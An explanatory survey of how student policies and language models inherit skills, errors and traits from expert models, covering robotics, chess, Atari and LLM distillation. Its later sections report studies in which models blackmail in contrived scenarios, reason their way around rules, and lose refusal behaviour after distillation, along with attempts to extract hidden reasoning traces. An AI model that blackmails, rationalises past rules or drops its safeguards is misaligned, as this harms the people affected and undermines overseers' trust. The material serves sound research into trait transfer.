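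Experts that know more than the student remain common because many of them teach well. *SOLO* (2026) describes a standard method for training walking robots, in which an expert trained on exact terrain data is distilled into a student that uses onboard sensors. Student driving policies in the CARLA simulator usually learn from experts that know the exact position and speed of every nearby vehicle.

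*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with reinforcement learning from the student's own observations. The experts knew the full state of a simulated walker, dog or humanoid, while the students used only the three most recent observations. DAgger gave the best results on all three tasks and took less computing time than reinforcement learning. In these tasks, a few successive observations mostly reveal hidden quantities such as velocity, so the student can work out what the expert knows.

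Random disturbances make this harder. When Song and colleagues added noise to the motors of the dog and the humanoid, reinforcement learning overtook DAgger, and its lead generally grew with the noise. According to their theory, each new observation adds to what the student already knows about the body's state when the body moves predictably, but unpredictable movement makes old observations go out of date, so the student may never become as certain as the expert.

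The expert's extra knowledge therefore helps if the student can recover it from its own history. This is why the air-hockey students with memory coped with a hidden puck far better than the student without it. *Perception-and-action system for humanoid robot task execution in construction* (2026) describes a student that replaces its expert's privileged signals with the last ten readings of its own body's state. A real robot running that student reproduced all eight actions in the test.

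Behaving like the expert must give the student a history that contains the missing information. The student in front of the two doors could get this information from the sign, but the expert never goes there. Walking robots avoid this problem because walking itself reveals their speed.

Extra knowledge is also harmless if the right action doesn't depend on it. A map may show which town lies beyond the next bend, but a driver steers around the bend the same way regardless. Song and colleagues measure this with the *action-prediction error*, the average of 1 minus the probability of the expert's most likely action given the student's history. For an expert that always picks a single action, this error is 0.5 in front of the two doors and 0 at the bend, though the student lacks information in both places.

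Engineers can lower this error by changing the expert. Song and colleagues trained experts with different amounts of motor noise and distilled each one into a student for a robot with a fixed amount. Some experts trained with more noise were better teachers than the expert trained with exactly that amount. Their actions were more predictable, and their students earned more reward, especially on the humanoid.

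*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) made a similar change to a driving expert. The expert no longer reacted to vehicles and pedestrians outside the student's camera view, and it drove more cautiously where speeds would be hard for the student to judge. The expert's own driving score stayed the same. On a benchmark of long routes, the student's score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100, with the same student design and amount of data. The extra caution may account for part of that gain.

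## Which of the expert's mistakes does the student copy, and when does it do better?

An expert can choose the wrong action even when it sees exactly what the student sees. Whether the student copies these mistakes depends on what pattern they follow as well as how many there are.

Suppose each state has one right action and four wrong ones, and the demonstrations contain many visits to every state. One expert's errors are *scattered*. In every state, it takes the right action 70% of the time and each wrong action 7.5% of the time. A student that learns these probabilities and samples its actions from them is also right 70% of the time. If it instead always takes its most probable action, it is right in every state.

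Another expert makes *systematic* errors. It is always right in 70% of the states and always makes the same mistake in the other 30%. The student has no examples of the right action in those states, so it is also right in only 70% of the states, however it picks its actions. Averaging several such students wouldn't help.

A student that takes the most probable action can be right even when most of the demonstrations are wrong. If experts choose the right action 35% of the time and no wrong action more than 25% of the time, the right action is still the most probable. But if 40% of the demonstrations share one mistake and fewer show the right action, the student makes that mistake every time and does worse in that state than its experts. When the right action is the most common, having more labels helps. With two possible actions and labels that are right 70% of the time, the majority of five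 labels is right 84% of the time, and the majority of 25 is right 98% of the time.

### Chess students that outplay their sources

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a student can earn more reward than the best of its experts. In their setting, k experts face the same states, each is equally likely to supply any label, and the student has unlimited data. It therefore learns the experts' average probabilities,

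$$\hat\pi(a|s) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\pi_i(a|s).$$

If the student samples from these probabilities, its expected reward is the average of the experts' rewards, which can't exceed the best expert's. To do better, it has to favour its more probable actions, which it can do by sampling at a low temperature. Zhang and colleagues proved that the student beats the best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if it would beat that expert by always taking the most probable action.

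Two kinds of data can provably let a student outperform the experts it learns from. One comes from a single expert that acts optimally except for occasional random actions. The other comes from several experts, each of which is right in its own part of the state space and acts at random elsewhere. With three such experts and four actions, the right action has an average probability of (1 + ¼ + ¼)/3 = 0.5 in every state, and each wrong action has a probability of 1/6. If the three parts are equally large, each expert is right half the time, while a student that takes the most probable action is always right. The theory scores each decision separately and doesn't cover how one move affects later states.

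Zhang and colleagues trained networks with 50 million weights on transcripts of human chess games from Lichess. The networks were given the moves and results, but not the board or the rules. Each network learned from players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players below 1000 and below 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The network trained on players below 1500 did not exceed 1500.

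Zhang and colleagues think the third student failed because stronger players' moves were less varied. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, mostly openings and endgames, the variety of moves fell as the rating limit rose. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who occasionally blunders at random, while players rated 1500 may share more of their mistakes. Three datasets are too few to establish this, especially since positions from the middle of a chess game hardly ever repeat.

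The improvement came mainly from a small number of positions. For the student trained on games by players rated below 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

The exact margin over the human players is less certain than the effect of temperature, because the players earned their ratings mostly against people, while the students earned theirs against Stockfish. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports that the rating of Ruoss and colleagues' chess network differs by about 600 points between human and engine opponents. The comparison between temperatures doesn't have this problem, because the same student faced the same opponents at each temperature.

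### Experts who write about what they know

Real experts often share misconceptions, so their errors don't cancel out. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) shows that a student can still beat all its experts if each expert contributes mostly where it is right.

Suppose two experts each know one half of a subject and share everyone else's misconceptions about the other half. If both write equally about everything, half the statements on each topic are right. If each instead writes 80% of its statements about the half it knows, that share rises to 80%. A student that samples from what it has learned then scores 80%, while each expert scores 50%. The earlier limit on sampling doesn't apply because the experts are no longer equally likely to supply each label.

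Abreu and colleagues tested this with simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. When the experts' errors were scattered, a language model trained on 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly, although each expert knew only 20% of the facts. In another test, each expert had its own areas of knowledge, covering 1% or 10% of the facts in total. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it was highest when experts wrote mainly about what they knew. However, each expert's false beliefs appear to have been random, so these results are better evidence for the value of specialists than for overcoming misconceptions that experts share.

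The student could also combine two facts when no single expert knew both, but with less success. On questions requiring one fact from each of two experts, a larger model scored 34%, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Its score rose above 60% when it wrote down the intermediate fact before answering.

None of this helps if the best action is missing from the demonstrations. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) distinguishes careless demonstrators from constrained ones, such as a person whose controls don't allow the robot's most efficient movements. Filtering out a careless demonstrator's errors can reveal good actions, but a constrained demonstrator may never have shown them. The student then has to learn the demonstrator's goal and find a better way to reach it.

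### Adding reward to a damaged expert

*Proximal Policy Distillation* describes an experiment that deliberately made neural experts for four Atari and four Procgen games worse by adding random noise to every weight. The noise then stayed fixed, so a damaged expert gives the same distorted probabilities every time a given state occurs, and its errors are largely systematic.

The paper's method combines student-driven distillation with reinforcement learning. Leaving out the parts that keep each update small, the student maximises

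$$\mathbb{E}[\text{return}] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big],$$

where λ sets how strongly the expert's choices count against the reward. Suppose the right action in a one-step task earns 1, the only other action earns nothing, and the expert gives the right action a probability of 0.1. The best compromise gives it a probability of 0.12 if λ is 5, 0.32 if λ is 1, and 0.91 if λ is 0.1. Reward can correct a systematic error, but the expert keeps pulling the student back towards it unless λ is small.

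The table gives scores as a percentage of the undamaged expert's. All the students were larger networks than their experts. The last row comes from a separate comparison on the same games.

| Policy | Atari | Procgen, new levels |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged expert | 34% | 65% |
| Student, expert-driven distillation | 40% | 63% |
| Student, student-driven distillation | 46% | 64% |
| Student, student-driven distillation and reward | 64% | 71% |
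| Student, reward alone | 38% | 71% |

Students trained by imitation alone performed about as well as their damaged experts. On Atari, students that learned from both the expert and the reward did much better than students that learned from only one of them, although the estimates are rough (the 95% interval for the combined method is 48% to 80%). On Procgen, the combined method reached 87% on the training levels, compared with 44% for reward alone, but it did no better than reward alone on new levels.

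Noise in the recorded actions is easier to overcome than noise in the weights. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025), random moves replaced up to half of an expert's moves in the Atari game BeamRider. The student scored 10,735 with half the moves random and 11,453 with none, while the expert scored 1,918. But the method also made the student explore, so filtering out noise can't explain all of the student's lead.

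### When the student is more capable than its expert

A student may also do better because it already knows more than its expert. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this with language models at OpenAI. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, used it to label new questions, and trained a larger model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do. Their main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

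$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{expert}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{expert}}.$$

In one image classification test, an old network called AlexNet got 56.6% of images right. A stronger network that had already learned from unlabelled images got 64.2% right when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. With AlexNet's labels, the stronger network therefore gained 7.6 points over AlexNet, about 42% of the 18.3 points it gained with correct labels.

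On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when expert and student were close in size, but almost nothing with the smallest experts. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. Much of the student's advantage probably came from useful knowledge it had gained in pretraining, with the expert's labels showing it which task to apply that knowledge to.

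Burns and colleagues then varied the pattern of errors while keeping the labels' accuracy the same. They used an expert whose features were a subset of the student's, so the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly, and the student hardly improved on that expert. When they placed the errors at random instead, the student did much better than its labels.

In a more extreme test, each question included the expert's answer as a suggestion. The student could then match the expert's labels by repeating the suggestion, and the share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. An expert's errors are therefore most dangerous when the student can easily predict them.

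Rewarding the student for being confident in its own answer, even when it disagrees with the expert, can reduce copying. For the smallest expert and largest student, this raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped less when the two models were similar in size, and sometimes made results worse. It would presumably also make the student more confident in mistakes it didn't copy from the expert.

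Students can also start to copy the expert's errors if they train too long. On language tasks, stopping when the student scored highest against the correct answers would have raised the recovered share by 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires correct answers. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found the same pattern in a mathematical analysis of simple image networks. With plenty of data, the student corrected the expert's labels early in training but could lose some of that gain if training continued.

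### Errors the student can represent

Later work gives a more precise account of which errors get through. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, split an expert's error e into a part the student can represent, e_in, and a part it can't, e_out. For a student that fits a weighted sum of fixed features by least squares, with unlimited data from one expert,

$$\text{student's error} = A + \|e_{in}\|^2, \qquad \text{expert's error} = \|e_{in}\|^2 + \|e_{out}\|^2.$$

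The student beats the expert only if ‖e_out‖², the average squared size of the expert error it filters out, is larger than A, the error the student would have even with correct labels. The student would copy a steering expert's constant pull to the left, but it might not copy a twitch that depends on fine details of the image if it has no feature for those details.

An expert's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its value as a teacher. Li and Cai describe two cases in which the experts have the same average squared error, 5, but the student has an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether most of the experts' error lies outside what the student can represent. The formula is exact only for linear students. A deep network can represent almost any error, so what it copies also depends on how easily it learns each one.

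Experiments with language models also suggest that a student gains more from an expert whose mistakes differ from its own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.85 between the similarity of the two models' mistakes and the student's improvement. Much of this reflects the gap in accuracy between the models, but a correlation of −0.35 remained after controlling for that gap. Part of the gain seems to come from knowledge that only the expert has.

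Researchers still disagree about the main cause of these gains. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three existing explanations: the student has more capacity, its weights are more strongly restricted during training, or its training is stopped early. It also studies students that have no more capacity than their experts and are trained to completion, and examines the effect of the number of expert-labelled examples. In earlier work, students trained on an expert's labels usually still did worse than students trained on correct answers, so *Trust Functions* (2026) presents a method for learning which of the expert's labels to trust.

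### Copying a blunder without losing the knowledge

A student can copy a mistake and still contain the information needed to avoid it. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a chess network trained to predict the moves of human players at different ratings. They chose positions where it predicted a blunder for weak players and the best move for strong ones. Simple classifiers applied to the network's internal calculations could detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to the queen, with about 96% accuracy at every rating.

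Jiao and colleagues then retrained only Maia-2's final layer to choose the best moves. In new positions at the lowest ratings, its accuracy rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The earlier layers had not changed, so they must already have supplied most of the information needed to choose those moves. But Maia-2 had learned from strong players as well as weak ones, and the retraining used the best moves as labels, so the experiment doesn't show that a student trained only on blunders would learn to avoid them.

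### The opponent's paddle

Some errors don't appear in the demonstrations. The warehouse robot that braked for a warning lamp acted correctly as long as the lamp worked. The lamp is a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the right action in training but isn't the reason the action is right.

Agents that play Atari Pong can learn a similar shortcut. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues trained Pong agents on relations between named objects, then distilled the agents into decision trees, which showed that they were relying on the opponent's paddle.

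A tree could have picked up this cue by itself, so the researchers also tested the neural agents by hiding the opponent. Agents that played from images did much worse, although they could still see the ball. Grandien and colleagues, who built on this work, see shortcuts as one reason neural agents fail in slightly altered games.

A student need not copy an expert's shortcut of following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. In ordinary games, both rules lead to nearly the same moves, so it is hard to tell from the demonstrations which one the expert uses. But a student that doesn't receive the opponent's position can't learn to follow the paddle. Delfosse and colleagues corrected their own agents by removing the opponent from the inputs.

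### Shortcuts the expert never used

A student can also learn a shortcut even when the expert acts for the right reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) names this problem, and its main example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The driver brakes for pedestrians, but the student may learn to brake when the light is on.

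Suppose a recording has 1,000 steps, including ten stops that each last ten steps, and the light shows whether the brake was on one step earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" starts and ends each stop one step late, so it differs from the driver's actions in only 20 steps and is 98% accurate. But when the student drives, the light is off at the start and only braking can switch it on, so the car never brakes. If pedestrians are hard to recognise in the images, the light may be much easier to learn from than they are.

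De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to what the student saw, for example by printing it on the screen in Atari games. The extra information made students trained by behaviour cloning perform worse. To fix this, the researchers trained a network that could use different subsets of its inputs, then found a good subset by letting the student act for reward or by asking the expert about selected states.

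A robot in *Learning from an Imitable Teacher* (2026) had a related problem. Its expert sometimes paused for 13 to 25 steps while an object settled, then carried on. The student planned only eight steps at a time and could stay still forever. Suppose a pause lasts 20 steps that all look the same to the student, and the expert moves only in the last. The most probable action is always to hold still, but a student that sampled its actions would move after 20 steps on average. Taking the most probable action removes scattered errors, but it can also remove a rare action the task depends on. *Proximal Policy Distillation* reports that policies that always took their most probable action tended to get stuck in Procgen, so it sampled their actions there.

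### What exposes each kind of error

The expert's labels for states the student reaches can reveal a shortcut that only the student uses. Suppose the student has learned to brake only when a dashboard light is on. If the car approaches a pedestrian with the light off, the expert's label is "brake", which contradicts the student's rule. These labels don't expose a shortcut that the expert shares. For example, a Pong expert that relies on the opponent's paddle will give bad labels if someone hides the opponent.

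Using several experts can expose errors that only one of them makes. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) estimates how reliable each demonstrator is. When the demonstrators' true expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the estimates were off by less than 0.004. When it was between 0.05 and 0.15 for all of them, the estimates were off by about 0.1 in most tasks because the method overrated poor demonstrations. A second stage of training corrected most of the resulting wrong labels.

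Agreement among experts cannot rule out an error they all share. Li and Cai point out that if the correct answer were higher by some amount and every expert's error were lower by the same amount, the experts' outputs would not change. They construct two cases with identical expert outputs but a different better expert in each, so no method can tell the cases apart without some correct answers. In their linear setting, comparing m experts leaves at most m − 1 unknown quantities, so the number of correct answers needed depends more on the number of experts than on the size of the student.

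Experts trained separately in the same game may all learn the same shortcut. For their mistakes to be independent, they need training tasks with different misleading cues, as Guillet and colleagues' pendulum experts had.

Reward can expose an error that all the experts share, but only if the error lowers the student's reward in the tasks where it practises. A car that never brakes soon hits somebody, which lowers its reward. In ordinary Pong, an agent that follows the opponent's paddle can win almost every point, so the reward does little to correct this habit. Hiding the opponent removes that cue, so training in that version would reward the student for following the ball.

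## Which skills and traits pass from one language model to another?

A Pong agent that follows the wrong cue may eventually lose points, but much of a language model's behaviour isn't scored. Its tone, its readiness to refuse a request and even its beliefs about the date can pass to a student whose answers are all correct, and ordinary tests of skill won't reveal them. Tang and Yen's student models, for example, learned only from correct answers to science questions but came to differ in how often they avoided harm to people.

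### Answers as demonstrations

To use a language model as an expert, engineers send it prompts and save its answers. They then train a second model to write the same answers, which is called *supervised fine-tuning*. This is behaviour cloning with each fragment of text as an action. An answer of 500 fragments gives the student 500 labelled states, but they all lie on the one path the expert took. The engineers don't need the expert's weights or probabilities, so the expert can be a model they can only use over the internet.

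The student has usually already learned to write through *pretraining* on a huge collection of text, and it may also have been trained further as an assistant. Fine-tuning adjusts this existing policy. On prompts unlike those in the training set, the student's behaviour depends on what it learned earlier and on how it generalises from the expert's answers.

### Style and ability

Early attempts to copy chatbots this way produced students that seemed more capable than they were. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues reported in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2023) that students trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style more than its ability. People rated the students' answers about as highly as ChatGPT's, but in targeted tests the students improved little or not at all on tasks that the training answers hardly covered. Style is easier to copy than facts because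 it appears in every training answer, whereas a given fact may not appear at all.

A student model can learn little about method from a final answer alone. A worked solution splits a hard problem into steps, and the student may be able to learn each of them. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, along with six smaller models distilled from it. According to *R1dacted* (2025), a study of R1's censorship, the distilled models' reported results in mathematics and coding are on a par with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini.

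*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises an OpenAI report on student models trained for coding and defensive security. Students that learned from an expert's exact reasoning outperformed those that learned from summaries of it, even after both groups had some reinforcement learning. OpenAI hides its models' reasoning from users, and attempts to extract it succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% of the time with the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

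Small students gain very different amounts from worked solutions. Tang and Yen trained three students with seven or eight billion weights on solutions by Qwen3-32B, a model about four times as large. With reworded versions of these solutions, accuracy on new science questions rose by 20 to 21 points for Qwen2.5-7B, by 8 to 10 for Ministral-8B, and by only about 3 for Granite-4.1-8B. With the original solutions, Qwen2.5-7B reached 55% and Granite 62%, while the expert scored 74% on a broader set of questions from the same benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder science questions, most students scored about the same as before training, so the skill they gained was fairly narrow.

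Training for longer on a small dataset can make a student generalise less well. When another seven-billion-weight Qwen model was trained on R1's solutions to old problems from a regional mathematics contest, its loss on unseen problems was lowest after 200 of 1,000 training iterations and then rose steadily. The choice of expert may also matter, but Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) call the effect of different experts' reasoning on a student's generalisation an open question.

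### The same prompts with different answers

Engineers can try to keep an unwanted trait out of a student by deleting the training answers that display it. Engels and Nanda of Google DeepMind (2026) reported in June that this often works surprisingly badly. They studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model:

- *Negative emotion*: a tester keeps telling the model it is wrong, and another model rates the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.
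- *Date confusion*: when asked to summarise documents dated 2026, the model doubts that the year is really 2026.
- *Blackmail*: in a highly contrived scenario, the model has an opportunity to blackmail someone and takes it.

To find out where these traits came from, they fine-tuned copies of the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. They used 10,000 prompts drawn at random from the training set of Olmo 3, an open model that showed none of the three traits strongly. The prompts were the same for every copy, but the answers came from different experts. One copy learned from the answers already in the Olmo set, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had written. The other copies learned from new answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1.

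Date confusion and blackmail depended on which model had written the training answers. Both traits persisted in the copy trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers but not in the one trained on Olmo's. With Kimi and GLM as experts, the students' scores also moved toward the experts' scores. These students showed less date confusion than their experts but more blackmail, so a student can have more of a trait than the model it learned from.

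Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the Olmo prompts replaced Google's own, and it hardly depended on which expert had answered them. Something specific to Google's prompts, or to Gemini's answers to them, probably causes it.

A model can get a low blackmail score because it doesn't notice the opportunity. Olmo itself almost never noticed. The Gemini copy trained on Olmo answers noticed slightly less often than the other copies, but it was also the least likely to attempt blackmail when it did notice, so its lower score was not just due to a loss of ability.

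### Why replacing answers works better than deleting them

Engels and Nanda then mixed the two sets of answers. They picked out the 734 prompts where either answer mentioned a date, for date confusion, and the 540 prompts where either answer involved playing a role, for blackmail. They trained new copies either with different answers on these prompts or with the prompts removed.

| Answers on the chosen prompts | Answers on all other prompts | Trait in the student |
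|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo set | Yes |
| Olmo set | Gemini | No |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini | Yes, almost as strongly as before |

Gemini's answers on 5–7% of the prompts were enough to produce the trait, and replacing those answers removed it. Deleting the same prompts had almost no effect.

The difference makes sense if the student fills gaps by generalising. Deletion leaves it with no examples of how to handle dates, but it can still generalise from the more than 9,000 Gemini answers that remain. Replacement gives it hundreds of direct examples of a different behaviour. Deleting bad demonstrations leaves the states they covered unlabelled, much as an expert's recordings lack examples of recovering from mistakes.

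Engels and Nanda think that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays roles, and that a student which learns to play roles also learns to blackmail. Roleplay can't be the only source, though, because almost every set of prompts they tried affected blackmail. Using Gemini's answers to just the 89 prompts on which at least one answer was a refusal, less than 1% of the total, raised the blackmail score. For date confusion, only the prompts that mentioned dates had a larger effect than expected for their number.

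### Seven explanations

Engels and Nanda considered seven reasons why deleting answers might fail. The table gives them with the evidence from date confusion and blackmail.

| Explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Pretraining fixed the trait, so no fine-tuning would remove it | Against: the same pretrained model lost the trait when the answers changed |
| The prompts don't cover the behaviour, so the student falls back on pretraining | Against: on the same prompts, the trait depended on the answers |
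| Certain prompts cause the trait whoever answers them | Against, for the same reason |
| *Subliminal learning*: answers carry hidden signals between models with the same initial weights | Against: Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had different initial weights |
| The student learns that it is Gemini and adopts what it already associates with Gemini | Against a simple version: the three traits didn't rise and fall together |
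| The student infers what kind of assistant would give all these answers, and takes on that assistant's other traits | Open, with mild support |
| The remaining answers contain faint versions of the trait, which the student exaggerates | Open |

The evidence for the sixth explanation comes from random mixtures of the two sets of answers. Date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers, while blackmail seemed to emerge with fewer of them. Engels and Nanda see this as mild evidence that the student gradually infers what kind of assistant wrote the answers. But a larger share of Gemini answers would also contain more of the faint examples of each trait, so a smooth rise fits the last explanation about as well.

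For negative emotion, the second and third explanations remain possible. The Olmo prompts may include few situations in which a model is repeatedly told it is wrong, in which case its response would come from pretraining. The evidence against subliminal learning also covers only the form that requires shared initial weights. Other experiments have found that traits can pass between unrelated models through data that never mentions those traits.

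### A replication with open models

An open replication covered parts of this work, using models anyone can download and 20,000 prompts from the Olmo set. In each test, the expert and student came from different model families.

The tendency to blackmail passed to one student but not another. The expert, Google's Gemma 4 31B, almost always chose blackmail when its instructions conflicted with its employer's plans. A student based on the pretrained Qwen3.5-9B did so at most 1% of the time. A much larger student, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, had already been trained as an assistant, and its rate rose from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the 844 roleplay prompts left the rate at 26%, but replacing the answers to those prompts with ones from a model that rarely blackmailed cut it to 9%. This agrees closely with the Gemini result, although 9% is still well above the replacement model's own rate of 2%.

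Unlike in the Gemini pattern, the student's level of negative emotion depended on the expert. The pretrained Qwen student learned from the answers of Gemma 3 27B, which is prone to expressing despair, after a filter had removed every answer with any trace of negative emotion. The student still averaged 0.68 out of 10 for negative emotion, more than a similar student taught by a Llama model. A stricter filter that removed twice as many answers only lowered the score to 0.63. Most of the emotional replies were mild, and the student was much less emotional than its expert.

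Perhaps Gemma's trait was strong enough to affect its ordinary answers, whereas none of the experts in the Google experiment had it as strongly. The replication also tested whether the student was negative because it identified itself as Gemma. Removing every answer that mentioned Gemma or Google stopped the student from identifying itself as Gemma, but it remained just as negative.

### Learning to rationalise

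A habit of reasoning can also pass from expert to student. *Motivated reasoning* means starting from a preferred conclusion and looking for arguments to support it. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, published on 30 November 2026, koghuashvili used an expert trained to favour gambles over guaranteed rewards. When a rule required the guaranteed reward, this expert sometimes argued its way around the rule.

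The expert, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with training in gambling, generated three training sets: dilemmas in which either choice was allowed, dilemmas in which a rule required the guaranteed option, and a mix of 90% everyday tasks and 10% dilemmas with the rule. The original Qwen3.5-9B, without that training, generated the same three kinds of set as a control. Students trained on the biased expert's reasoning and answers became motivated reasoners. The effect also appeared in Gemma 4 12B and in a Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, so the expert and student didn't need to share initial weights.

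The first set is the hardest to filter. No choice in it breaks a rule, so a filter that looks for broken rules would delete nothing. The student could still learn to prefer gambles and to construct arguments for them, and those habits lead to violations once a rule forbids the gamble. Engineers sometimes distil a reasoning expert to avoid the side effects of reinforcement learning, but the student may still acquire any side effects the expert picked up from its own reinforcement learning.

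### Does censorship pass?

Chinese language models often refuse to answer questions about politically sensitive events or repeat the government's account of them. American companies that train students on these models' answers want to know whether the students will do the same. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) found that students don't necessarily pick up this behavior. The three work for CTGT, an American AI company that builds models for finance.

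Their expert was DeepSeek V4 Flash, and their student was OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, which learned from DeepSeek's reasoning on financial problems. They asked each model questions in matched pairs. For example, they paired a question about the famine during China's Great Leap Forward with one about the Soviet famine in Ukraine in the 1930s. Four models from different American companies scored each answer from 0 to 100 for censorship. Comparing the scores within a pair helps separate avoidance of Chinese topics from a general reluctance to discuss grim events. The table gives the averages for 76 pairs on core political topics.

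| Model | China-sensitive questions | Matched questions | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (expert) | 71.21 | 25.76 | 45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before distillation | 15.75 | 15.32 | 0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B taught by DeepSeek | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |

The student improved at financial reasoning without becoming more censored. A version that learned from its own corrected answers improved just as much, so the DeepSeek expert added little that the student could not have produced itself. Semafor's headline, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, overstates this result, because the experiment did not remove DeepSeek's censorship, which the student never had.

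CTGT has a commercial interest in the answer, though it published its questions, data and models for others to check. Independent evidence is mixed. *R1dacted* tested DeepSeek's six distilled students on 10,030 prompts about censored topics and shows a refusal by one of them. Four of the six started from Qwen, a Chinese model that may already have avoided such topics, so a refusal by one of these four may not have come from R1. The other two started from Meta's Llama, which makes them a cleaner test of whether refusals pass from R1 to its students.

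The open replication found clear transfer. The pretrained Llama 3.2 3B, as the student, learned from the expert, Qwen3.5-9B, on the 20,000 varied prompts. A filter found and removed only four prompts that it flagged as touching on sensitive Chinese topics. The student still denied about 35% of the documented facts in a set of questions on such topics, compared with about 1% before training. Adding 660 prompts about China with honest answers from another model lowered this to about 5%. When Qwen answered the added prompts instead, the figure rose to 48%.

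### When a trait passes

CTGT's experiment and the replication differ in too many ways to identify one cause for their different results. The finance data were narrow, while the Olmo prompts covered many kinds of request. GPT-OSS-120B had already been trained as an assistant and had its own way of answering political questions, while the Llama student was still learning from Qwen how to act as an assistant. The students also differed in size, and the two tests measured censorship differently. A more informative experiment would train one copy of a student on DeepSeek's finance answers and another copy on its answers to varied prompts, then repeat both runs with a student that had already been trained as an assistant.

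Across the experiments, what the student learns to do in related situations matters more than whether the trait itself appears in the data. Deleting the most relevant prompts did not remove date confusion, blackmail or censorship, but all three fell sharply when another model answered those prompts instead. If engineers know which situations bring out a trait, supplying better answers for those situations is more promising than searching for bad answers to delete. This is harder when the connection between the situation and the trait isn't obvious, as with roleplay and blackmail.

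Earlier training as an assistant may protect a student from taking on an expert's traits, but not reliably. Nemotron learned blackmail despite such training, and Tang and Yen's students, all finished assistants, became more like their experts in how they treated harm. A strong trait in the expert does not guarantee transfer either. Gemma blackmailed almost every time, but the smaller Qwen student showed no sign of it, though it took part in the scenario and used its tools inconsistently. Tang and Yen found consistent effects with Qwen3-32B as the expert, but weaker and less regular ones with a Mistral model.

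*Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) found that larger training sets can bring out traits that were too faint to detect in students trained on smaller ones. A student trained on a few thousand answers may therefore show no sign of a trait that would appear if it were trained on more answers from the same expert. The paper also found that when the expert had several traits at once, they competed instead of simply adding up, and that transfer was noisier between model families.

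### Do refusals survive distillation?

Distillation can weaken a student's own safety training even if the expert is safe and the data are harmless. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used everyday instructions to distill three small assistants from larger ones in the same families. They tested two formats, one with the special markers that normally separate the user's messages from the assistant's and one in plain text. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each student complied with on the test where its safety declined most.

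| Student | Before | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, with markers | Trained without an expert, with markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |

The last column shows the control students, which were fine-tuned on the reference answers in the same dataset without the expert's probabilities. For Gemma and Qwen, this fine-tuning did as much damage as distillation, so those students didn't inherit the weakness from their experts. Llama did worse with an expert than without one. Plain text protected Gemma and Qwen well but brought smaller gains in following instructions.

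Budathoki and colleagues think the student's format matters most, but their results for Gemma suggest that the combination of the student's and expert's formats matters too. Compliance was 51.4% when both models saw the markers, 18.3% when only the student did, and 16.9% when only the expert did.

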